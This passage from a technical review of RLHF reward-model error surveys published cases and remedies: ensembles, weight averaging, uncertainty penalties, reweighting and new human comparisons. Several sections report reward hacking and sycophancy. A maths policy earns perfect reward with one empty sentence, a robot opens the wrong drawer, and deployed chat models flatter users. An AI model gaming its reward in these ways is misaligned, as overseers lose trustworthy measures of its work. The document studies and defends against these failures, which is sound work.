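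This separation suggests that a monitor could use these activations, but the researchers already knew which responses exploited the reward model. Two groups of responses with different styles would probably separate in the same way even if both were good. To detect an exploit this way, a developer would need examples of it, or would have to flag every unusual response and read it.

Their proposed remedy, R2M, feeds the policy's activations into the reward model and updates the reward model throughout training. It works like this:

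1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and R2M stores its final-layer activations.
2. A small added module combines these activations with the reward model's own representation of the text. The combined part starts with no weight in the score, which rises to 30% or 40% during training.
3. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats them as a new comparison.
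4. It trains the added module and the scoring layer on these comparisons, with an extra term that spreads out the scores within each prompt. The rest of the reward model stays fixed.

This needs no new human labels and adds little computation. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, R2M raised the win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 30.2% to 38.2%, or from 28.4% to 34.5% after correcting for length. On summaries of Reddit posts, a smaller policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The Llama policy's responses were also shorter than those from ordinary training. Replacing the activations with random noise removed the benefit, so they seem to contain useful information.

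Step 3 is the weak point because the new comparisons come from the reward model's own scores. If an apology gets the highest score, R2M labels it the better response and trains the reward model to rate it higher still. In one of the paper's control experiments, the researchers updated only the scoring layer with this kind of self-labelling, without the policy's activations. The win rate on summaries fell from 75.3% to 66.9%, although it rose slightly on chat.

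Huang and colleagues argue that the term that spreads out the scores doesn't favour errors, because random noise cancels out on average. That holds for errors that vary randomly each time a response is scored, but a reward model that overrates apologies does so every time, so this error doesn't cancel out. The benchmark gains are good evidence that R2M improves training in general, but they don't show that it would have stopped the apologies. A developer using it would still need independent ratings.

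### Near-perfect scores for wrong answers

Exploitation is easiest to measure on tasks with known answers. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult US mathematics competition. The only reward came from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They recorded how many final answers were correct but didn't use this in training.

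| Reward model | Average score during training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Never above 3% to 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

The two policies exploited different weaknesses. The Qwen reward model checks each step for mistakes, and a solution's overall score is its lowest step score. The policy trained against it learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical mistake, so it gets the maximum score.

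A check for near-identical outputs or a check on length would catch this collapse immediately. The spread of scores would also fall to zero, so more training on the same scores couldn't get the policy to solve problems again.

The policy trained against the Skywork model was harder to diagnose because it wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of its score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 for the reworded solutions. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, or 43%.

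Much of the remaining 57% probably comes from features that survive a rewording, such as the number of steps or the look of the equations. It doesn't reflect better reasoning, because correct answers stayed near zero during training. Rewording itself doesn't seem to lower scores much, since it changed a larger Skywork model's scores for ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average. Still, rewording the untrained policy's solutions would have been a more direct control.

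The policy was also very small for such hard problems, so it rarely produced a correct solution that training could reinforce. The experiment has no comparison run that rewarded correct answers. A stronger policy might have gained some real skill along with the bad habits, and the next case shows how such gains can hide the problem.

### A success rate that hides a new failure

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported a policy that improved at its task while exploiting the reward model. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that judges success from camera images. They measured the results with the simulator's record of which drawer had moved.

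| Reward used in training | Change in success rate | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| The simulator's record of success | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. Training raised the success rate by more than half, and a developer who tracked only that rate would have seen only the improvement. Training with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect. On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

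Robometer also looked accurate before training. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. Wrong-drawer failures made up just 17% of all failures, and the overall figure is a weighted average:

$$0.17 \times 0.54 \;+\; 0.83 \times 0.91 \;\approx\; 0.85$$

The 0.91 is for the other failures, in which the robot usually made little progress. These were easy to recognise, and there were so many that they hid the failure that mattered.

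Luo and colleagues explain the result with the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, which multiplies each outcome's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. When a strong penalty lets training change the policy only a little, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the policy's overall average. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average for all attempts was 0.32. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though successes scored slightly higher.

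This gives a check that developers can run before training:

1. Sample a few hundred outputs from the starting policy.
2. Label those that contain a particular failure.
3. Score all the outputs with the reward model.
4. Expect the failure to spread if its average score is above that of the outputs it could replace.

The last step depends on the task. When the robot had to stack a red cube, it chose between two cubes by position, so wrong stacks could become more common only by replacing correct ones. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the scores for wrong and correct stacks in three arrangements, and predicted that wrong stacks would increase in one of them. After training, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The check gave the right prediction in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. However,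 both tasks were simple, and the check works only for failures that someone has thought to label.

They also corrected the reward. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place and rendered the images again for Robometer to score, so opening the wrong drawer earned nothing. Success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. There is no such simulator for text responses, but the check before training is easy to apply to them.

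Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had already derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. If a fraction $p$ of the starting policy's responses agree, the exact solution changes that fraction by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the responses that agree and $m_0$ is the average over those that correct the user. The factor $p(1-p)$ keeps the change small when the starting policy almost always corrects the user.

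Comparing ordinary average scores is reliable only when the penalty is strong. Suppose 10% of responses agree with the user. Nine tenths of these score 0, and the rest are charming enough to score 5. Every response that corrects the user scores 1. The agreeing responses have the lower average, 0.5, and under a strong penalty ($\beta = 5$) their share falls slightly, to 9.6%. Under a weaker penalty ($\beta = 1$) it rises to 39%, because training then strongly favours the few responses that score 5. A developer who plans to optimise hard should therefore also check how common the failure is among the highest-scoring responses.

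### Habits that reached deployed models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a word count helped uncover a habit in ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, a safety researcher who had noticed goblins and gremlins in the model's metaphors asked colleagues to include those words in a review of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but the words became even more common with GPT-5.4.

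OpenAI then found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which makes them about 78 times as frequent per response as elsewhere. Next, it compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with those words.

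This reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, yet during training the words increased by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because later models learned from text that earlier ones had written. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the habit too.

A single goblin in an answer is harmless, so reviewers reading one response at a time had little reason to object. A useful test for any reward signal is to compare how it scores outputs for the same task with and without the suspected feature. The case shows a policy exploiting a flaw in its reward signal, but it doesn't show what caused the flaw, because OpenAI doesn't say how it produced the Nerdy reward.

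Flattery is harder to count than uses of the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

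OpenAI's offline evaluations before launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because the user results were positive. It finished the release on 25 April 2025, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began a full rollback the next day. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests and said that concerns about behaviour could block a launch even when user tests look good.

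The user trial was a poor independent check on the new reward because it also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences. If people tend to approve of a flattering answer when they read it, both the reward and the trial results improve as flattery increases. The testers' unease was the only evidence from a different source.

The update clearly shows a badly weighted reward signal, but it is only partial evidence of out-of-distribution error. Users may really have liked the answers they rated, in which case the signal recorded their preferences correctly and OpenAI gave it too much weight. The policy may also have moved towards kinds of flattery that few users had rated, where a reward model's scores could be wrong. OpenAI's account gives no scores or labels that would distinguish the two explanations.

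### Reward model error or labeller preference

The same flawed policy can result from a reward model that learned something the labellers never wanted, or from one that correctly learned a preference of theirs that the developers would reject. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. A reward model that learns this preference predicts its labels well, and more labels from the same people would only reinforce that preference.

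Developers can find out which fault is present by asking people to judge the suspected flaw on its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 responses to add it while keeping the content the same. The model then rewrote them again without the feature, so that both versions were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three language models used as judges.

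The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, which is worse than chance, so these look like reward model errors. For lists, they disagreed on only about 15%. The reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and people mostly chose it too, so a policy that writes too many lists may be producing what labellers prefer. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'.

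Comparing the choices pair by pair is important because the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. If people and a reward model each chose flattery half the time, independently, their overall rates would match but they would disagree on half of the pairs.

With 100 pairs per feature, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points. The people who judged these pairs had not labelled the reward models' training data, and the original labellers may have had different tastes. A developer who can still reach the original labellers should ask them to judge the edited pairs, and then ask a second group with more time or expertise. The reward model is wrong if it rewards a flaw that the original labellers reject, while the labels are wrong if the original labellers like the flaw and the second group rejects it.

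A judge trained on the same labels as the reward model can miss the reward model's errors, because it learns the labellers' preferences from the same choices and has the same gaps where nobody compared responses. Suppose the policy's responses become much longer and their true quality falls by 0.5. If the reward model adds 1.5 points for the extra length and the judge adds 0.8, the proxy score rises by 1.0 and the judge's score rises by 0.3, which looks like confirmation of a smaller improvement.

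A judge that never saw those labels helps only if it has different weaknesses. In the same experiment, the three language model judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. A developer who had used one of these models to check for sycophancy would probably have concluded that the policy was improving.

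## Reducing the variance or its effect on training

A developer with an unreliable reward model can change how scores are computed, how strongly they influence the policy, or which comparisons the reward model learns from. Most of these remedies leave shared error in place.

| Remedy | Effect on verifier variance | Effect on shared error | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average several models' scores | Reduces it | None | A training run and a scoring pass per model | All the models overrate the same flaw |
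| Average several models' weights | Reduces it | None | A training run per model | The models share one pretrained network's flaws |
| Estimate uncertainty from the last layer | Limits the damage | Limits it only for unfamiliar text | Very little | The network represents a flawed response as a familiar one |
| Predict a range of scores | Limits some of the damage | None | Very little | The range is wrong on unfamiliar text |
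| Make the policy cautious where scores vary | Limits the damage | None, or makes it worse | Several models or scoring layers | The models agree on a mistake |
| Reweight old comparisons | Can increase it | Corrects part of it | Retraining the reward model | Few old responses resemble the new ones |
| Collect new comparisons | Reduces it | Corrects most of it, but not the annotators' own biases | Labelling and delay | The annotators like the flaw |

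### Averaging several reward models

Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining several models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean with a penalty for variance. The penalised reward is

$$\bar r - \lambda s^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean score, $s^2$ is the variance across models and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Afrin and Shihab, the cautious rules could substantially reduce over-optimisation, particularly with noisy labels. Eisenstein and colleagues' results were more negative, because their ensembles still rewarded flaws that all the members shared.

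The rules can pick different responses. Suppose five reward models all score a familiar response 1.1, and score an unfamiliar one 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The unfamiliar response has the higher mean, 1.3, but its lowest score is 0 and its variance is 1.45. The lowest-score rule and the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1$ both pick the familiar response. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty picks the unfamiliar response, by 1.16 to 1.1.

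The right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the scores. If every score were 10 times larger, $\lambda = 0.1$ would be enough to reverse the choice. The lowest-score rule has no coefficient to tune, but its penalty grows with the size of the ensemble. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five averages 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 averages 1.9 below.

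Afrin and Shihab compared several rules on school maths problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five public reward models scored them. Ranking the answers by mean score selected a correct one on 10.0% of 120 test problems. Ranking by lowest score and ranking with a variance penalty each reached 10.8%, or one more problem. The best single reward model reached 7.5%, and a perfect choice would have reached about 37%. Across all possible ensembles, using five reward models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The language model solved few of these problems, so the test could easily miss small differences between the rules.

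A penalty on disagreement may add little because averaging has already dealt with much of what it measures. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and an independent part $u$. For the average of $J$ models, Afrin and Shihab derive

$$\text{error variance} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{average disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Five reward models whose errors have a shared variance of 1 and an independent variance of 0.1 have a disagreement of 0.08, and their mean has an error variance of 1.02. Five models with no shared error and an independent variance of 2 disagree 20 times as much, but their mean has an error variance of 0.4. A rule that penalises disagreement would penalise the better ensemble much more.

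### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

Ten separate reward models take ten times the storage of one, and each has to score every response. Banerjee and colleagues put the storage at about 90 GB for ten copies of Gemma 2B, compared with 9.34 GB for ten scoring layers on one shared copy. Training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each member of the ensemble also saves memory, but the model still has to score every response once with each adapter.

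*WARM* (Ramé et al., 2024) averages the weights of several reward models instead of their scores, so only one model has to be run. The two methods are identical for scoring layers on the same frozen network, because the average of $w_m^\top\phi$ is the average weight vector times $\phi$. For fully retrained networks they are only approximately the same, and the networks need a common starting point so that their weights correspond. This rules out models with different pretraining seeds, which made the best ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. The merged model also can't show how much the original models disagree, so a developer should measure that before merging.

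A single reward model can also provide a measure of uncertainty. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, give the formula behind the last-layer method mentioned earlier. If $e$ is the network's final representation of a prompt and response, the uncertainty of its score is

$$b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \epsilon I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

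The sum runs over every response in the labelled comparisons, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $b$ depends on the data and the confidence level. The developer inverts $M$ once. With 4,096 features, computing each uncertainty then takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than the billions that a 7-billion-parameter model needs to process one token. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network.

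The formula can underestimate uncertainty because $M$ adds up single responses, while comparisons give information only about differences between responses. Suppose 1,000 comparisons all pair responses with five bullet points each. They give no information about how much a bullet point is worth, but $M$ for that feature is about 2,000 × 5² = 50,000, so the formula gives an uncertainty of only 0.11$b$ for a response with 25 bullet points. Using the matrix $H$ from the linear model, which adds up differences, would avoid this mistake.

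Zhang and colleagues don't penalise each response separately. They look for the scoring weights, within the range consistent with the data, that make the policy's average response look worst compared with a set of reference responses. This subtracts

$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

from the policy's average reward, where $g$ is the difference between the average representations of the policy's responses and the reference responses. If half the policy's responses are 200 words longer than the reference and half are 200 words shorter, the average length difference is zero and this feature adds no penalty. This makes sense in a linear model, where too high a weight on length overrates the long responses as much as it underrates the short ones. Penalising each response separately would discourage both. Zhang and colleagues report that their method beat ordinary training and earlier uncertainty penalties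 in human-assisted evaluations on HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries.

A reward model can also output a mean and a variance for each response, as in Lou and colleagues' *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Model* (2024). This adds almost no computation, but preference comparisons give limited information about the variance. If scores are normally distributed, a mean gap of 2 with a combined variance of 4 predicts the same 84% to 16% split between two responses as a mean gap of 1 with a combined variance of 1. The predicted variance can also be high because annotators disagree, even with plenty of labels. The network has to extrapolate the variance as well as the mean on unfamiliar text.

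### Making the policy cautious where scores vary

Banerjee and colleagues leave the scores alone and limit how far the policy can follow the noisy ones. They illustrate the problem with three possible responses that start out equally likely. The response with the lowest true reward also has the noisiest score. They drew 1,000 sets of scores around the true rewards and found the best policy for each set. The policy ended up worse than the starting one 39% of the time when it ignored the variances, and 0.15% of the time when it used them. (The smaller figure would be one and a half draws out of 1,000, so it presumably comes from a fitted curve.)

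Their method multiplies the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its score, $\sigma^2(x,y)$. They give the ideal policy as

$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)}\right)$$

so a response needs a high score relative to its variance to become much more likely.

This formula can't be quite right, because it depends on the arbitrary constant in the scores. Solving their penalised objective exactly gives

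$$\pi(y|x) \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-c}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\right)$$

where $c$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. Adding 5 to every score also adds 5 to $c$, so the policy stays the same. The table compares the formulas for three responses that start out equally likely, with $\beta = 1$.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
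|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Variance of the score | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share with an ordinary KL penalty | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Share under the published formula | 3.3% | 85.2% | 11.5% |
| The same, after subtracting 5 from every score | 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Share under the exact solution | 19.6% | 70.8% | 9.6% |

The mistake doesn't affect their experiments, which optimise the penalised objective directly. However, the exact solution has the side effect of favouring low-variance responses even when they score no higher. If two responses have the same score and start out equally likely, but their variances are 4 and 0.5, the policy ends up producing the low-variance one 78% of the time.

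For each of seven combinations of policy and reward source, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and 80 with the variance-weighted penalty. In one combination, GPT-2 learned from the average of the ten scoring layers described earlier. A larger reward model served as the gold reward. The share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy was 29% with ordinary PPO and 5% with the penalty. The average gold reward was 0.31 with ordinary PPO and 0.34 with the penalty, a difference that could be due to chance.

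In the other six combinations, which used prompted language models as judges, the share of worse policies fell by 5 to 29 percentage points, again with no significant difference in average reward. Banerjee and colleagues report every reduction as statistically significant, but with 80 runs on each side, the three smallest, of 5 to 7 points, could easily be due to chance.

The ordinary runs also had a much weaker KL penalty. Their coefficient was 1, while the cautious runs used the variance as the coefficient, with a median of at least 3.8 on the benchmark prompts. Any stronger penalty keeps policies closer to the starting policy and to each other. Giving the ordinary runs the same average penalty would show how much of the improvement came from treating noisy responses differently.

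### Errors that are neither independent nor unbiased

The theory behind the method assumes that each score equals the true reward plus a normally distributed error. The errors must average zero and be independent from one response to the next.

Real reward models' errors aren't independent. Suppose a new style raises the true reward by 0.3 on each of 100 prompts, and each measurement of that improvement has an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the style appears harmful only 0.1% of the time. If all 100 errors come from a single wrong weight on that style, they don't cancel, and the style appears harmful 38% of the time. A harmful style can appear good for the same reason.

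Errors that don't average to zero are worse, because the method then relies on the very scores that are unreliable. Suppose response B in the table contains an apology that every reward model overrates, as in the earlier example. The models give B similar scores, so its variance is low. B would make up 24.5% of the policy's responses under an ordinary KL penalty and 70.8% under the cautious method.

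The runs with prompted judges couldn't reveal this problem. The judge gave a range of plausible scores for each response, and the researchers drew the reward at random from that range. They defined the true reward as the midpoint, so the errors averaged zero. They also redrew the reward each time, and ordinary training already tends to average out such noise.

The GPT-2 runs used a separate gold reward model, which makes them a better test. But all 80 runs used the same ten scoring layers, so they varied the policy's training, while the theory is about the chance of getting a bad reward model.

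### A revised method

In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, a revised version of this work, the same researchers allow errors to be correlated, but still assume that they average zero. They prove that the safest small update has the highest ratio of true gain to the standard deviation of the measured gain. If the errors are uncorrelated, this means replacing each score with

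$$\frac{r(x,y) - c_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)}$$

where $c_x$ is an average of the scores for that prompt, weighted towards those with low variance. Subtracting it removes the arbitrary constant. For the three responses in the table, $c_x$ is 1.59 and the adjusted scores are 0.35, 0.82 and −1.18, so training reinforces B most. In practice the researchers use this uncorrelated version, because they have no estimate of the correlations.

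Using the variances helps only if they are reasonably accurate. In one simulation, the policy had a 3.4% chance of ending up worse than it started when training didn't use the variances, and a 0.8% chance when training used their exact values. The chance was 2.3% with variances estimated from five models, but 5.2% with variances estimated from three, which is worse than not using them.

The researchers then trained 20 scoring layers on a shared 1-billion-parameter Llama network, using about 9,700 human comparisons. Each reinforcement learning run used one layer's scores as the reward and the other 19 to estimate the variance. This tests the theory more directly, because the reward changes from run to run. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy scored lower after training than before on a separate gold reward model.

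| Limit on KL divergence | Ordinary training | Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Scores divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 28% | 27% | 7% |
| 2 nats | 47% | 46% | 6% |
| 8 nats | 64% | 62% | 5% |

The variance penalty, which is Coste and colleagues' rule with the $\lambda$ that worked best for them, made almost no difference here, but dividing by the variance helped a lot. The researchers rescaled the divided scores to the size of the original ones, so a weaker reward signal doesn't explain the improvement. The benefit was smaller for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, where the risk at 8 nats fell from 38% to 25%.

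The reduction in risk may be smaller in other settings. When the researchers solved for the best policy exactly, on fixed sets of 16 responses per prompt, dividing by the variance reduced the risk only from about 29% to 24% when all 16 started out equally likely. They also repeated the Qwen experiment with five scoring layers instead of 20. Ordinary training uses one layer in both versions, but its risk at 0.5 nats rose from 28% to 48%, so the results depend heavily on which runs they include. The paper gives the number of Qwen samples as about 20 in one place and 60 to 69 in another.

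The proof doesn't cover full-length responses either. It requires updates too small to push any response's probability to zero, and some responses start with probabilities so low that no usable update is small enough. The researchers also drew only one response per prompt, so subtracting the prompt's average would always have given zero. They subtracted the average for the whole batch instead.

Dividing by the variance makes the arbitrary constants affect training again. It favours low-variance responses if every score for a prompt is 3 above the batch average, and high-variance ones if every score is 3 below. Sampling several responses per prompt, as GRPO does, solves this problem.

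### Why unlimited old comparisons can still mislead

A reward model that can't represent the true reward can only approximate it, and the best approximation depends on which responses people compared. Suppose the true quality of an answer $x$ hundred words long is $2x - 0.25x^2$, which peaks at 400 words. The reward model is a straight line in $x$, and every labelled comparison is between a 100-word answer and a 300-word one. The 300-word answer is better by 2 points, so the fitted slope approaches 1 point per 100 words as the number of labels grows.

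Now the policy starts choosing between answers of 500 and 700 words. The reward model scores the longer answer 2 points higher, but it is really 2 points worse. The best straight line for the policy's current answers has a slope of −1 point per 100 words, but training on a million more of the old comparisons would only set the reward model's slope more precisely at 1. Retrained models would all have this same slope, so the mistake is entirely shared error.

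Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to find that better fit without new labels. They give each old comparison the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)\;\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that wrote the labelled responses. If the old data included a few comparisons between 500-word and 700-word answers, these would now count for much more. The method requires the old policy's probabilities, so it can't directly use comparisons of responses from unknown sources.

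This weighting would give the best reward model of its type for the current policy if data were unlimited, but with limited data a few heavily weighted comparisons can dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to the largest weight. The rest of the bound shrinks at best with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a largest weight of 100 could take 10,000 times as many comparisons.

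The first test of the method used a toy problem with two continuous choices and a very small neural network as the reward model. Ordinary training stalled, while retraining with the full weights brought the policy close to the best possible result in three rounds.

In the language model experiments, they trained the policy, retrained the reward model with new weights, and trained the policy again. In each new round, they measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model supplied both the labels and the final judgements. The table gives the policies' win rates against the reference responses.

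| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the Pythia 1B summary result is an average over several seeds. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

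Most of this improvement may come from changing the KL penalty. In a separate set of single runs on summaries, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Loosening the KL penalty in ordinary training also helped, but less than the full method.

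The language model experiments also barely used the weights, because Ackermann and colleagues raised each one to the power 0.001 to keep them stable. A comparison whose original weight was $e^{100}$ times another's counted only about 10% more after this change. Powers up to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend. The toy problem shows that reweighting can work, but the language model results are mainly evidence for training in stages with a moving KL reference.

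### Collecting comparisons on the policy's responses

New comparisons are the most direct remedy, because they show what people think of the responses the policy now writes. Ackermann and colleagues avoided them because they are slow and expensive to collect. A developer can do it in rounds:

1. Pause training and sample several responses per prompt from the current policy.
2. Have people compare random pairs, plus pairs that include the highest-scoring response.
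3. Retrain the reward model, and check it on some of the new comparisons that it didn't train on.
4. Resume from the current policy, and measure the KL penalty from there. With PPO, also reset the network that predicts future rewards, since it learned from the old scores.

The new labels need enough weight to correct the reward model. In the straight-line example, suppose the developer adds 2,000 comparisons between 500-word and 700-word answers to 50,000 old ones. The slope falls only from 1 to 0.87, so the reward model still favours longer answers. The slope wouldn't reach zero until the new comparisons equalled the old ones in number or total weight. Real networks are more flexible than a straight line and can often fit both sets of comparisons, but a reward model could still score well on the combined data while failing on the new responses.

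Automatic labels are cheaper but may not help. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method that retrains the reward model on the policy's new responses, using synthetic labels. In summarization tests with the Pythia 1B policy, the method averaged a 57.1% win rate, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training, though its results varied widely between seeds.

In their experiments, Gleave and Irving found no benefit from trying to save on labels by choosing the prompts on which reward models disagree most. In August 2026 Afrin and Shihab reported a small pilot that measured the effect of this selection on a trained policy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO for three rounds, using either high-disagreement prompts or the same number of random ones, and used a separate reward model to judge the results.

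Across three pairs of runs, the high-disagreement version scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average difference was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. The pilot provides no reliable evidence of a benefit, but it was too small to rule one out. With three pairs, the exact test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, even when all three differences are positive. Six positive differences out of six would give 0.03.

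The labels came from the ensemble's own average score, not from people. They can't correct an error that all its models share, and they are least reliable where the models disagree, so human labels on the same prompts might be more useful. Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to choose most comparisons at random or from the top-scoring responses, and only some by how much the models disagree.

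### Two worked choices

Suppose five reward models are retrained, and the score gap they give the same pair of responses varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.4 on labelled pairs and 2 on the policy's own pairs. When people compare 400 of the policy's pairs, a single model matches their choices 60% of the time, and the average of the five matches them 70% of the time.

The developer should train on the average of the five reward models' scores. Averaging reduces the seed noise from 2 to about 0.9, and the averaged scores agree better with the human comparisons. If five models take too much memory, the developer can average their weights instead and check that the merged model still matches about 70% of the human choices. Dividing the scores by their variance is worth trying in a short run with several responses per prompt. If a noise of 0.9 is still as large as the typical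 score gap between two responses, the next step is to collect human comparisons on pairs of responses from the policy.

**All the models share the same error.** Suppose the policy has started adding apologies. The five models score the apologetic version of an answer 1.5 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but people prefer the plain version 70% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the true gap is about −0.85, so the shared error is 2.35. A single model's mean squared error is 0.2² + 2.35², or 5.56. Averaging any number of retrained models could remove at most 0.04 of this, which is less than 1%. A variance penalty with $\lambda = 1$ would subtract only 0.04 from the gap, and dividing by such a small variance would reinforce the apologies more.

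The developer should stop training and go back to a checkpoint from before the apologies spread. People should then compare answers that differ only in whether they apologise. If people's preference is the same across topics, 200 such comparisons would measure the gap with a standard error of about 0.15. The developer can add these comparisons to the training data with enough weight to reverse the reward models' preference for apologies, then check the retrained reward model on new responses from the policy.

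This works only if the people labelling the new pairs dislike the apologies. If the original annotators prefer them, the developer needs different annotators, clearer instructions or an explicit penalty for unnecessary apologies.
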